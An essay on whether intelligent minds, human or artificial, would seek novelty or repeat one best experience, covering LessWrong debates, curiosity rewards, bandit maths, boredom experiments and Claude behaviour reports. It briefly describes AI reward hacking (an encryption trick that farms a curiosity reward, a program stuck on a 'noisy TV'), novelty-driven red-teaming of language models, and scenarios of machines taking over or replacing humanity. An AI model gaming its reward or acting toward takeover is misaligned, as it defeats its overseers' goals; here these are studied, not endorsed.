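
Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, made the case most directly in 2011. He thought practically any system with goals would develop boredom, just as it would develop a desire for energy and raw materials. Doing the same thing over and over is a common bug, and an agent that has to do science, invent technology and build spaceships must avoid it. On his account, evolution gave people boredom as a rough approximation to efficient search. A wide class of machines would develop it automatically, so programmers would not have to work out how human boredom functions and build it in by hand.

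Another commenter pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, paths of many short moves and an occasional very long one. The commenter called these mathematically optimal and expected a superintelligence to have better boredom than people do. Lévy flights are the best method only under certain conditions, such as when targets are sparse, but the example shows very different searchers arriving at similar habits.

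Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in 2009 that people could sort human values by the kind of creature likely to have them.

| Who would probably have them | Values |
|---|---|
| Any intelligent being or optimiser | Power, resources |
| Creatures with roughly human-level brains | Boredom, knowledge |
| Anything under evolutionary competition | Reproduction, survival, family |
| Competitors that cannot copy their minds | Individual identity, fear of death |
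| Competitors that cannot stimulate their own pleasure directly | Pain, pleasure |
| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Intelligent creatures that cannot directly prove what they believe | Honesty, reputation, piety |
| Creatures from one particular environment | Salt, sugar |
| Creatures with one particular history | Mozart, specific religions |

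Dai put boredom second because he thought a creature that clever which keeps doing the same thing has probably got stuck in a local optimum, an option better than everything close to it but not everything further away. He expected many of these values to survive in a future with continuing competition. If a single machine rapidly improved itself and took over, as Yudkowsky feared, Dai thought only the top row would be likely to survive without special effort. His list therefore supports universal boredom less than it seems to, because it ties boredom to brains about as good as ours and doesn't imply that far better ones would have it.

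A third commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's answer explains how a mind could come to lack boredom but doesn't address the critic's claim that such a mind would lose to its rivals. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky was picturing a machine with no rivals, and proposed looking at animals instead. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to tolerate extremely dull lives, while parrots, dogs and cats suffer from them. Animals that tolerate monotony tend to have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow habitat, so they can adapt through natural selection. Long-lived animals in changing conditions have to learn. Intelligent competitors keep changing each other's surroundings, so they would all have to keep learning, and the commenter thought they would therefore keep getting bored. The commenter was willing to stop fearing a world of paperclip makers, provided that competition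 continued.

The evidence from animals is thin. The commenter judged which animals mind boredom largely by whether they move around, and listed molluscs among those that don't get bored, although octopuses are molluscs that live only a few years and have a reputation for curiosity. The larger problem is that the survey shows at most that boredom is common among animals that need to learn, not that boredom is the only thing that could make a mind learn.

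One reader of *Value is Fragile* argued instead that evolution might more easily produce a mind that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then stops, because the second needs a rule for stopping. The same reader soon realised that this argument equally supports a mind that does the same drudgery forever.

### A reward for learning

The most developed theory on this side comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked since 1990 on what he calls artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as a kind of compression. Somebody who knows Newton's law of gravity can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits than somebody who has to list every position. He calls data beautiful, for a particular observer, to the extent that the observer can encode it briefly. Data is interesting while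 its beauty is increasing:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer's state at time t, B is the beauty of the data to that observer, and I is how interesting it is. A computer works in steps, so in practice the agent's reward is the number of bits it has just learned to save:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

In this version, h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, p(t) and p(t + 1) are its compression programs before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each program needs to encode that history. Both programs must compress the same history, or the result would depend on how much new data had arrived as well as on what the agent had learned.

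Suppose an agent has logged the height of the sun every hour for a year, in 100,000 bits. It notices the daily cycle, rewrites the log in 20,000 bits and earns a reward of 80,000 for the bits it saved. Then it notices the seasons, which saves another 15,000. The remaining 5,000 bits are measurement error, which the agent can't compress, so its reward drops to zero and it gets bored with the log, even though the log is now as beautiful as it will ever be.

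Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for learning progress, so it earns nothing by sitting in the dark, where it can already predict what it will see, or by watching static, which it will never be able to predict. This is very close to Yudkowsky's account of novelty, and Schmidhuber posted his paper three days after Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty*. *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010) later called learning progress the agent's "fun". Such an agent would have no reason to replay one excellent experience forever, since it would soon have learned everything it could from it.

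The remaining question is why a mind would have this reward. Schmidhuber argues that a short description of the past usually captures some regularity that will continue, so any system with goals should compress its history in order to plan better. He also cites experiments in which a reward for curiosity helped programs collect their ordinary rewards faster. But he acknowledges that this makes curiosity a means to something else. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time could discover whether curiosity was useful in its environment and behave accordingly. He recommends building curiosity into real learners because finding this out from scratch could take them far too long. He assumes that explaining the past is worthwhile, and sets aside cases where curiosity does harm. The theory therefore describes precisely how a mind would behave if somebody gave it this reward, but is much weaker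 evidence about whether other minds would seek novelty.

Schmidhuber makes bolder predictions about the future in *Falling Walls*, a Scientific American essay he wrote ahead of a 2017 conference in Berlin. He expects a huge variety of curious machines rather than a single ruling one. Their goals will partly conflict and change quickly, and they will compete and collaborate intensely to survive. He expects them to spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, with humans playing no significant role. He thinks this is fine, because he sees human civilisation as one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity.

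In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he added that machines that are not free to set their own goals will not become as smart as machines that are. He still connects curiosity with growing ability in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), his history of self-improving machines, which includes a section on combining curiosity with self-improvement. If he is right, builders who want the most capable machines will have a reason to make them curious, even if curiosity would not arise by itself.

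His essay also contains a less comforting prediction, that some machines will stay fascinated by life at least as long as they don't fully understand it. This follows from his formula, under which a machine that had learned all it could about human beings would find them dull.

### Exploring only as much as pays

Tyler more or less gave the standard reply himself, with his example of a gold-mining agent that would get bored with unprofitable scientific research but never with digging holes. Such an agent searches efficiently and spends nearly all its time digging holes.

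*In Praise of Boredom* describes the same pattern in a paperclip maximiser. At first it would put a lot of its resources into looking for better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. It would use the best method found so far to do the actual work, and it might harvest for a very long time before making any paperclips. As further thinking brought ever smaller improvements, it would think less and produce more. Yudkowsky wondered whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age for a similar reason, because they have less time left to use what they discover.

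The fullest version of the reply is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It grants that a mind with no interest in finding things out would do badly, but argues that a mind could investigate without enjoying it. Such a mind could estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it could expect to do if it knew something, and investigate whenever this outweighed the effort required.

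Many discoveries turn out to be useful in ways that nobody could have estimated, as when a curious person pokes at an odd patch of soil for no reason and finds treasure. But a mind without human curiosity could learn from such cases which oddities tend to be worth investigating. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, and look at discoloured soil only when that took little effort. Human curiosity isn't obviously better at this. People were satisfied for a long time with the explanation that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, and students often find the far more useful mathematical explanation dull. A mind that already calculated what was worth investigating would have as little use for human curiosity as a shopper would have for a pill that made them love opening car doors, since the pill wouldn't get the shopping done any faster.

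If Anyone Builds It applies the same reasoning to boredom, using the example of a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try them. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once the expected gains became tiny, it would turn the other 999,999,999 galaxies into copies of the best one it had found. It would explore more than any human could, but still repeat itself in almost every galaxy.

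Mathematicians study this trade-off with what they call the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Suppose one machine pays out on 60% of plays and another on 50%. The gambler doesn't know these rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how little exploring a good strategy can do. Any strategy that performs well whatever the rates turn out to be must, on average, play the worse machine at least about ln T / d times in T plays, when T is very large. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and d measures how much evidence an average play of the worse machine gives that it isn't really as good as the better one:

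d = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Dividing by 0.0204 is the same as multiplying by about 49, so the gambler has to play the worse machine about 49 × ln T times.

| Total plays | Plays of the worse machine | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 450 | 4.5% |
| 1 million | about 680 | 0.07% |
| 1 billion | about 1,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound describes what happens as the number of plays grows without limit, so these figures are only an illustration, and the first row is the least reliable. But the general pattern is clear. In a billion plays, the gambler gives up about 100 wins out of 600 million by exploring.

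The number of exploratory plays never stops growing. Between the millionth play and the billionth, the gambler goes back to the worse machine about 340 times, in case the early results were misleading. One LessWrong reader had asked whether an AI that wanted to fill the universe with the best possible moment could ever be sure of having found it. By this calculation it could not, but it would need to check alternatives so rarely that it would spend almost all its time repeating the moment it had judged best.

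### Changing payoffs, rivals and endless problems

This assumes that the slot machines stay the same. Suppose the casino picks at random which machine will be the better one every 10,000 plays, and announces each new pick. The gambler then has to start learning again each time, and spends about 4.5% of plays on the worse machine for as long as the game lasts. If the casino does this every million plays, the share settles at about 0.07%. Without announcements, the gambler would also have to keep checking for changes, which would use more plays. So exploration need not fade away, and how much remains depends on how fast the world changes. The cheesecake example avoids this problem by stipulating that tastiness stays the same once the eater has learned it.

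Still, this gambler chooses between the same two machines forever. Changing conditions keep a mind exploring, but it will keep learning new things only if those changes also bring new kinds of situations.

Rivals seem the most likely source of those. Once a competitor has studied your best method, it can look for a way to beat you, so you need another method. In an exchange some years after Tyler's, one commenter doubted that this would continue indefinitely. Beginners at a game have few coherent strategies and middling players have many, but the number shrinks as players approach perfection. Chess databases of perfect endgame play contain none of the tactics people love, only baffling moves that happen to win. Designers of popular video games have to keep changing the rules to stop one winning strategy from taking over, but nobody will change the universe's rules to prevent this.

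The same commenter pointed to contests between small computer programs, which simple, fast replicators tend to win because thinking uses computing resources. If that holds more widely, competition could eliminate curious minds and leave only simple replicators, something like locusts. Competition could also end. A machine that gained complete control would have no rivals to learn from, and a few equally strong machines might agree to divide everything up and leave each other alone.

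The commenter's opponent thought that the universe, unlike chess, has no single strategy that solves it. No program can settle every case of the problem behind the Busy Beaver numbers. On this view, if problems like that matter for making paperclips, a paperclip maximiser will have interesting mathematics to do forever. The reply was that a proof about all possible cases shows little about the few that come up in practice, and that an agent can often avoid the hard ones.

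Whether an endless supply of problems keeps a mind busy depends on how much it can still gain by solving them. Suppose the quality of each new method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After 999 attempts, the best so far will score 0.999 on average, and one more attempt will raise that average by about a millionth. If every discovery instead raised output by 1%, however many had come before, a mind with enough time left would always have a reason to look for the next one. Making paperclips seems more like the first case, because a tonne of steel can make only a limited number. Searching for theorems, or for ever larger Busy Beaver numbers, would be more like the second for a mind that wanted them.

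Variety can also come from having many goals. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* thought of boredom as many parts of the brain, each signaling that the current activity hasn't helped with its own goal lately. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that wants 200 strange things and combines them into one score. If the score always rose in proportion to the amount of each thing, the AI would put everything into whichever took the fewest resources to produce. If each additional unit of a thing added less to the score, the AI would divide its efforts among many of them. The resulting universe would be more varied than one filled with a single kind of cheesecake, though each of the 200 parts might be just as repetitive.

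A mind could also be curious by accident. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that training might lead a language model to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as evolution did with people. It adds that an AI with a basic drive to explore might well replace that drive with something more efficient. This is in some tension with the claim that minds protect their goals, because a mind that valued discovery for its own sake would give up the drive only if it saw the drive as a mere tool.

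### Whether the search would be worth anything

Even a mind that wants only paperclips has to explore to make them. One reader of *Value is Fragile* asked how such a mind's future could be dull if it had to master fusion, space travel, nanotechnology and the dismantling of planets. Another imagined several paperclip maximisers, with slightly different ideas of what a paperclip is, spreading from different galaxies, and thought this might be quite interesting, though not preferable to humanity.

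The cheesecake eater's search uses a whole galaxy for a million years, a far larger scale than all of human history. If conscious beings carried out such a search and cared about what they found, it might contain more value than everything that has happened on Earth so far. The future would then have some value, though it would still be a terrible waste because the search uses only a billionth of what is available.

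On the opposite view, the search would contain little or nothing of what people like about discovery. A machine without consciousness would learn physics without anyone enjoying it. It would study whatever was useful to its goals, so it would have no reason to explore music or friendship once it no longer needed to influence anyone who cared about them. It might also hand the exploring to a separate system. *In Praise of Boredom* describes hypothetical aliens who all replay the most exciting level of the most exciting video game while unconscious machines look for a better one. Their civilisation explores very efficiently, but every life in it is the same. So even if capable minds will search for novelty, it doesn't follow that anyone in the future will lead a varied life.

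Schmidhuber's agents look like a better prospect, since they want learning for its own sake. When Schmidhuber presented his theory at a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky suggested an easier way to earn the reward, which he later described in his 2011 paper. The agent could build a device that encrypts a long, monotonous sequence and then reveals the key. If the sequence is a million zeros, the encrypted version looks like static and takes about a million bits to store. With the key, the agent can regenerate it from a few hundred bits and a short program, saving nearly a million bits. The device then repeats the process with a new key. The formula treats each repetition as another tremendous discovery, because it counts the bits saved and not how much one discovery resembles the last. Most people would call it the same trick with different random numbers, and it is not obvious how to rule such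 tricks out without specifying in more detail what people find interesting.

The LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* is more hopeful about curious successors. Its writer guesses that a species of machines that killed humanity and then colonised the universe could still achieve perhaps 70% of what humans might have, whereas a paperclip maximiser would turn everything into meaningless squiggles. The 70% figure applies to machines that keep actively learning, but these machines also start from a model trained on human culture and have rewards similar to human ones, so curiosity accounts for only part of it. The essay gives no figure for a successor that shared only our curiosity.

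## What people and AI systems do when they can repeat themselves

The argument about boredom assumes that people want novelty for its own sake, and not only as a way to find better options. Psychologists have found some evidence that people use novelty to find better options, but less evidence that they want it for its own sake. Researchers can also now observe what AI systems do when they have no particular task.

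### Bored students

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana, Wilson and colleagues proposed that boredom prompts people to look elsewhere when they have little left to learn from a task. In the first of three experiments at Princeton, 25 students spent about an hour predicting numbers between 0 and 100, and earned more points for closer guesses. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, the computer picked them at random. In the rest, it showed the students each number before they had to predict it. The students rated how bored they were on every fourth guess.

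Students were most bored when the computer showed them the answer and least bored when there was an average to learn. They were also less bored by games in which their predictions improved more, and this improvement accounted for about 26% of the variation in boredom between groups of games. These results fit Yudkowsky's account and Schmidhuber's theory, in which an activity becomes dull once there is nothing left to learn from it. The random games fit less well, because they also had nothing to teach, yet students rated them less boring than the games that showed the answer. This may be because it takes a while to be sure that there is no pattern.

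In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another of a randomly chosen type. Each game could last up to 100 guesses. The students would have earned the most points by staying in the games that displayed the answers, but nobody played one of those games to the end. They stayed longest in the games with something to learn, giving up points to escape a task they had already mastered.

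Geana and colleagues offered two explanations. Sampling more games might have taught the students to recognise the random ones sooner, which would have raised their scores. Or people may have a general bias towards exploring, acquired through evolution or while growing up, even when it doesn't benefit them. The second explanation is closer to wanting to explore for its own sake. But the students gave up little money by exploring, since the bonus for a good score was at most $7, on top of $12 for taking part.

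The third experiment varied what the students could look forward to. Forty of them spent 20 minutes choosing between two virtual slot machines. Some expected to watch an entertaining educational video afterwards, some to count the words in an article on mathematical typography, and the others to play another simple game. Those expecting the video found the slot machines more boring than those expecting the word count. Students who were more bored also tried the less familiar machine more often, but the link was significant only in games with six choices, where they could use what they learned, and not in games with a single choice.

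Boredom therefore seems to depend on a person's alternatives as well as on the task. This complicates the thought experiment about the mind that replays its best experience, because that mind has nothing better to do by its own standards. People in its position might not be bored either if boredom depended only on what they were missing. But the first experiment suggests that boredom also responds to having nothing left to learn, in which case they would be bored very soon.

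The samples were small and came from one university, and some published statistics don't match the sample sizes. For example, the tests in the second experiment imply 24 participants instead of 20. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Is boredom only a tool?

In a companion paper, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, worked out when an ideal agent should abandon a task that is going well. Their agent moves through a series of prediction tasks that resemble one another, so that each tells it something about the rest. It gets better at a task the longer it stays, and earns more, but learns less from each further attempt. They approximated the value of the information from staying and from switching as

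V(stay) = E(current) / ((N − 1)(n − 1))

V(switch) = E(new) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of tasks the agent has tried, n is the number of observations it has made in the current task, and each E is the size of the error it expects to make on its next prediction, either in the current task or in a new one. If the two errors are equal and the agent has made 11 observations, the information from a new task is worth ten times as much as another observation in the current one. But both values shrink as N grows, and at the 21st task they are a tenth of what they were at the third.

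The agent weighs this information against the reward it could earn by staying. It should leave even rewarding tasks quickly at first, then stay much longer later on because it already knows what the world is like. In simulations, this agent learned the overall pattern sooner than one that exhausted every task, and under some settings it also earned more reward. Like a paperclip maximiser, an agent with only this kind of boredom would grow less restless as it ran out of things to learn.

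Two members of the same group later extended the idea with two co-authors. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (2022), Mayank Agrawal, Marcelo Mattar, Jonathan Cohen and Nathaniel Daw argued that boredom signals the value of exploring the outside world, while mental fatigue signals the value of pausing to think over what one already knows. In both cases a person gives up some reward now to do better later.

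These theories explain why a creature would have boredom, but novelty could still have become an end in itself, as sex did. To test this, an experimenter would have to offer people something new that could not help them. In 2009 the neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka ran a similar experiment with monkeys. The animals preferred to learn a few seconds early whether they would get a large or small drink of water, although knowing did not change the drink. They seem to have wanted the information for itself, or at least to have disliked waiting without it.

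In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left students alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button that gave an electric shock. The students had already felt the shock and had said they would pay to avoid another, but 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once. They can't have expected much benefit from it. But the shock was familiar and so wasn't very novel, and the result may show only that people dislike having nothing to do.

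Wanting to escape an unpleasant feeling is also different from valuing variety. A drug could satisfy someone who only wanted to stop feeling bored, but the 2009 argument depends on people objecting to a life like Peer's even when the person living it is content. An hour-long experiment can't show that they do, because the objection is a considered judgement about a whole life. The experiments also can't show whether a repeated experience loses nearly all its worth or only some of it.

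### Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

Programmers who wanted curious machines had to build the curiosity in. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a numerical reward. This works badly when rewards are rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. In 2015, a DeepMind program mastered dozens of other Atari games but scored zero on this one, because it explored mostly by pressing buttons at random.

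One remedy was to reward surprise. The program also learns to predict what it will see next, and gets extra reward when its prediction is wrong. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley trained a program this way on *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game itself, and it learned to get through about 30% of the first level. In a larger study the following year, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs on curiosity alone in 54 games and simulated environments. Many did well by the games' own scoring. A program that lost a life went back to the start, which it could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. This worked partly because game designers reward progress with new scenery, whereas the real world isn't designed to do so.

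Burda's group also demonstrated the best-known failure of the method. They put a television in a virtual maze and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. Since the program could never predict the next picture, every press brought more reward, and it became much slower at finding its way through the maze. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Static on a screen has the same effect, because the program is rewarded for surprise even when there is nothing to learn.

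Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress avoids the problem in principle, though progress is hard to measure. A simpler method, also from Burda and colleagues in 2018, has the program predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network that takes the current screen as input. The error is large for unfamiliar scenes and shrinks as they become familiar, and the program no longer has to predict random events. The program averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against about 4,750 for a typical human player. Random channel changes are less likely to distract it, although a stream of entirely new images still could.

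By 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test. It learned a range of strategies, from highly curious ones to ones that only pursued points, and a separate part of the program chose among them by how many points they earned. Go-Explore, from researchers at Uber, did well on the hardest games by recording the places it had reached, returning to promising ones and exploring from there. More recently, researchers have rewarded one language model for novelty so that it finds more varied ways to provoke bad answers from another model.

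This history partly supports both sides of the dispute about whether capable minds seek novelty. Programs given only a goal often explored too little to reach it, which supports Schmidhuber's advice to build in curiosity. But the novelty that curious programs sought depended on the exact formula used to reward it, and a small mistake in that formula left them watching a television instead of exploring. Agent57 also turned its curiosity up or down according to how much reward it earned, as Yudkowsky expected an optimiser to do. None of these programs could rewrite its own goals, so we can't tell from them whether a machine with that ability would keep its curiosity.

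### Two copies left to talk

A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, in which people complain about boredom and praise discovery. In the terms of the 2009 argument, it is therefore closer to a successor that has inherited human values imperfectly than to a mind with arbitrary goals. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 could talk freely. Nearly all of the conversations soon turned to consciousness, and most ended in expressions of gratitude, cosmic unity and silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one of the 200. One conversation contained a spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The model also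 entered this state in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role.

The repetition came mostly from conversations the copies could not leave, though it closely resembles a mind settling on one wonderful experience and replaying it. When Anthropic let the copies end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any of the blissful material appeared.

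Later models behaved differently. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for several generations of Claude, again from 200 conversations each. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emojis in 66% and 57% of conversations. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. Some pairs began by inventing a task or question, but usually abandoned it within a few turns.

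The bliss probably didn't reflect a deep preference, since it disappeared within two generations. A simpler explanation is that a language model continues a text in whatever way seems likely, and once a conversation has become repetitive, more repetition is likely. The results do suggest that learning from human writing doesn't by itself produce a reliable habit of getting out of loops. It is harder to say how far people differ, because nobody has made pairs of people talk for 30 turns with no topic, no shared history and no way to leave.

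Anthropic also studied what Mythos Preview did when a user kept sending only the word "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model usually settled on a form of entertainment and developed it over 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, it wrote about eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia who set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". It also often invited the user to write something different. This behavior resembles what a bored person might do, and the model introduced a good deal of novelty unprompted. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi".

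### What models choose to work on

A model that produces repetitive output may not prefer repetition, so its choices are also useful evidence. For the April 2026 report, Anthropic offered models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, asked them to do the one they preferred, and converted the choices into ratings like those used for chess players. The models tended to prefer harder tasks, Mythos Preview most of all. The harder tasks in the set were also generally more novel, with a correlation of 0.76, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether difficulty or novelty attracted the models.

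In follow-up tests, Mythos Preview liked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as it liked inventing languages. The language task lost much of its appeal when Anthropic reduced it to writing a simple vocabulary list. The model also chose designing an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, although it considered the filter more useful. It often dismissed practical tasks on the grounds that good solutions already existed.

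In September 2026 Anthropic reported a more controlled test in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote groups of tasks that differed in only one quality. One such quality was generativity, which is how much a task calls for invention instead of reproducing what is already known. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 preferred more generative tasks, up to the top of the scale. The other Claude models in the comparison largely lacked this preference.

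Some of the most capable models have a taste for invention, which Anthropic thought was less closely tied to their training than traits such as their aversion to harm. This slightly supports the view that novelty-seeking comes with intelligence. But all these models learned from human writing and came from one company, so they could equally have inherited the taste from humans. Its absence from closely related models also suggests that it is easy to lose.

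A model can prefer inventive tasks without preferring variety. If it likes inventing languages best, it might choose that task every time and have no way of noticing, since it normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Neither experiment asked a model to choose between doing its favourite task for the hundredth time and doing something less appealing that it had never tried. That choice would be much closer to the thought experiment about boredom.

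It is also unclear how far to trust what models reveal about their preferences. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Opus 4.7 was giving "the approved answers" about its preferences and experiences. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model said in 94% of its replies that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A model's choices between tasks are better evidence than its descriptions of its feelings, but training can shape those choices too.

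### Fifty answers to one question

A model can give similar answers in separate runs even if it doesn't repeat itself within any single run. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked every model they tested 100 open questions that people had put to chatbots, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

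Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Two answers to one question share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% already scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

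They didn't dispute that the answers about time were concentrated. In their own sample of 750, from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. They summed up the variety as an effective number of comparisons:

K = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each comparison's share of the total. If two comparisons were equally common and there were no others, K would be 2. For the full sample it was 6.2, but that included 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that committed to one, it was 1.86.

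The model produces each answer without seeing the other 49, so the result is more like 50 people independently using the same cliché than one person repeating it. It doesn't show that the model likes rivers. Fun theory left open whether novelty counts within each mind or across a whole civilisation, and this is a small, real example of that problem, since each answer may be new to the run that produced it even though the collection is monotonous.

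The way companies train models probably contributes. Suppose human raters give a river metaphor 8 out of 10 and every alternative 7. If training rewards each answer separately, a model scores best by choosing the river every time, because the reward doesn't count variety across answers. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences made a model's answers less varied than training it to imitate good examples. The thought experiment about boredom has the same pattern, except that these raters might value variety a great deal if someone showed them all 50 answers together.

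The loss is also far from complete. Jiang and colleagues wanted developers to train models for diversity so that users would not have to request it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and that the less common metaphors appeared even without a special request. The models had learned many alternatives from human writing and could still produce them, but seldom did so unless asked.

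## The case that repeating the best experience loses nothing

One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* had no objection to a future without novelty. Yudkowsky had suggested that aliens with no fear of repetition might collapse themselves into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else. The reader saw no reason why people shouldn't do the same, at least once they had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

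Suppose that only pleasure makes a future good, and that the best possible experience is worth 10 points and feels just as good every time. Then the second repetition is also worth 10 points, and so is the billionth. Anyone who values the later ones less has to explain why, because the mind having them enjoys them exactly as much.

This position combines two claims. The first is that boredom is bad only because it feels bad, so a mind that can't feel it is no worse off. The second is that variety is good only for its effects, such as teaching people useful things or keeping pleasures fresh. Both are necessary to conclude that repetition loses nothing, because someone could accept the first and still think a varied life better than a monotonous one that feels equally good.

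### Bliss without boredom

The British philosopher David Pearce gives the fullest defence of the claim about boredom in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He blames boredom on feedback mechanisms in the brain, which pull people back from lasting happiness because discontent helped their genes spread. He thinks most people would sometimes be bored, depressed or anxious even in a recreated Garden of Eden. If so, boredom is a poor measure of how good a life is, and people would have no reason to keep it once they could remove it.

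Pearce's extreme example is a rat with an electrode in its brain's reward circuitry. It presses a lever to stimulate itself for days on end, choosing this over food, sleep or sex, and apparently never gets bored. Neuroscientists have since found that wanting something doesn't always mean enjoying it, so the frantic pressing doesn't prove that the rat is in bliss. Pearce thinks people could one day choose a more refined version of this life, and that a utilitarian should regard the choice as legitimate. According to *Book Review*, Bostrom also urges readers not to dismiss permanent bliss reflexively.

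Pearce doesn't expect most people to choose it. He predicts that our descendants will have far more diverse states of mind than we do, partly because raising dopamine levels tends to widen the range of activities an animal finds rewarding. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he gives the same answer to critics who fear that a blissful species would get stuck in a state well short of the best. He adds that even such a state would be much better than the present, and that getting stuck in paradise is, in a sense, what some people want.

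Hill's *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018) reaches a similar view of boredom from Christian theology. Many theologians now describe heaven as endless progress, partly to answer the worry, familiar from Williams, that eternity would become unbearably tedious. Hill thinks an unchanging heaven answers it better. He argues that people don't automatically get bored when activity stops, and that a serene person who wants only to continue as they are cannot become bored.

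Hedonists still care who inherits the future. They reject Yudkowsky's example about boredom, but they need successors to be conscious and to value pleasure. They would agree with him that a successor that made paperclips and felt nothing would be worthless.

### Editing boredom out

The LessWrong post *Utopic Nightmares* considers removing boredom from everybody. It suggests that boredom was useful while people still had important things to discover. Once further progress brought them almost nothing, they could delete the feeling or let each person control when to have it. People already avoid company that makes them miserable, and the post treats editing boredom as a more thorough way of doing the same thing. If life then seemed less exciting, people could edit that reaction too.

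The post concludes from this reasoning that a society that gave every child the best possible genes and upbringing would end up with people who were identical in body and mind. The writer admitted to being horrified at first, but pointed out that the present would horrify even a fairly intelligent person from the past.

Most readers who objected said variety was useful because people might enjoy having friends who weren't copies of themselves, and because a uniform population would be more vulnerable to disease and other surprises. The writer could answer that people who can edit boredom can also edit what they want from friends, and that a powerful AI could deal with surprises. One reader suspected that some people value diversity for its own sake but had no argument for this.

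Another reader, who held creativity as a terminal value, considered an unchanging life, or one that cycled through a finite set of states, morally equivalent to death. The writer asked whether this reader would accept a way to feel exactly the same thrill if real discoveries ever ran out. The reader would rather die, and compared the offer to a drug that makes its users happy forever but cuts them off from reality. Losing touch with reality is a separate objection from repetition, because someone can have endlessly varied hallucinations or repeat a real experience.

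*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to the post, uses a toy model. An imaginary agent tries to keep as many futures as possible within its reach, and V(t) is the number it can reach at time t. Its feelings, R(t), depend on whether that number is going up:

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c

The constant c determines how the agent feels when nothing changes. Suppose V rises from 100 to 110 and then stays there. An agent with c = −3 feels 7 and then −3 at every later step, which is a simple form of boredom. An agent with c = +3 feels 13 and then 3. The second agent is much happier, though both are in the same situation. The essay therefore objects that removing boredom would improve people's feelings without improving their well-being.

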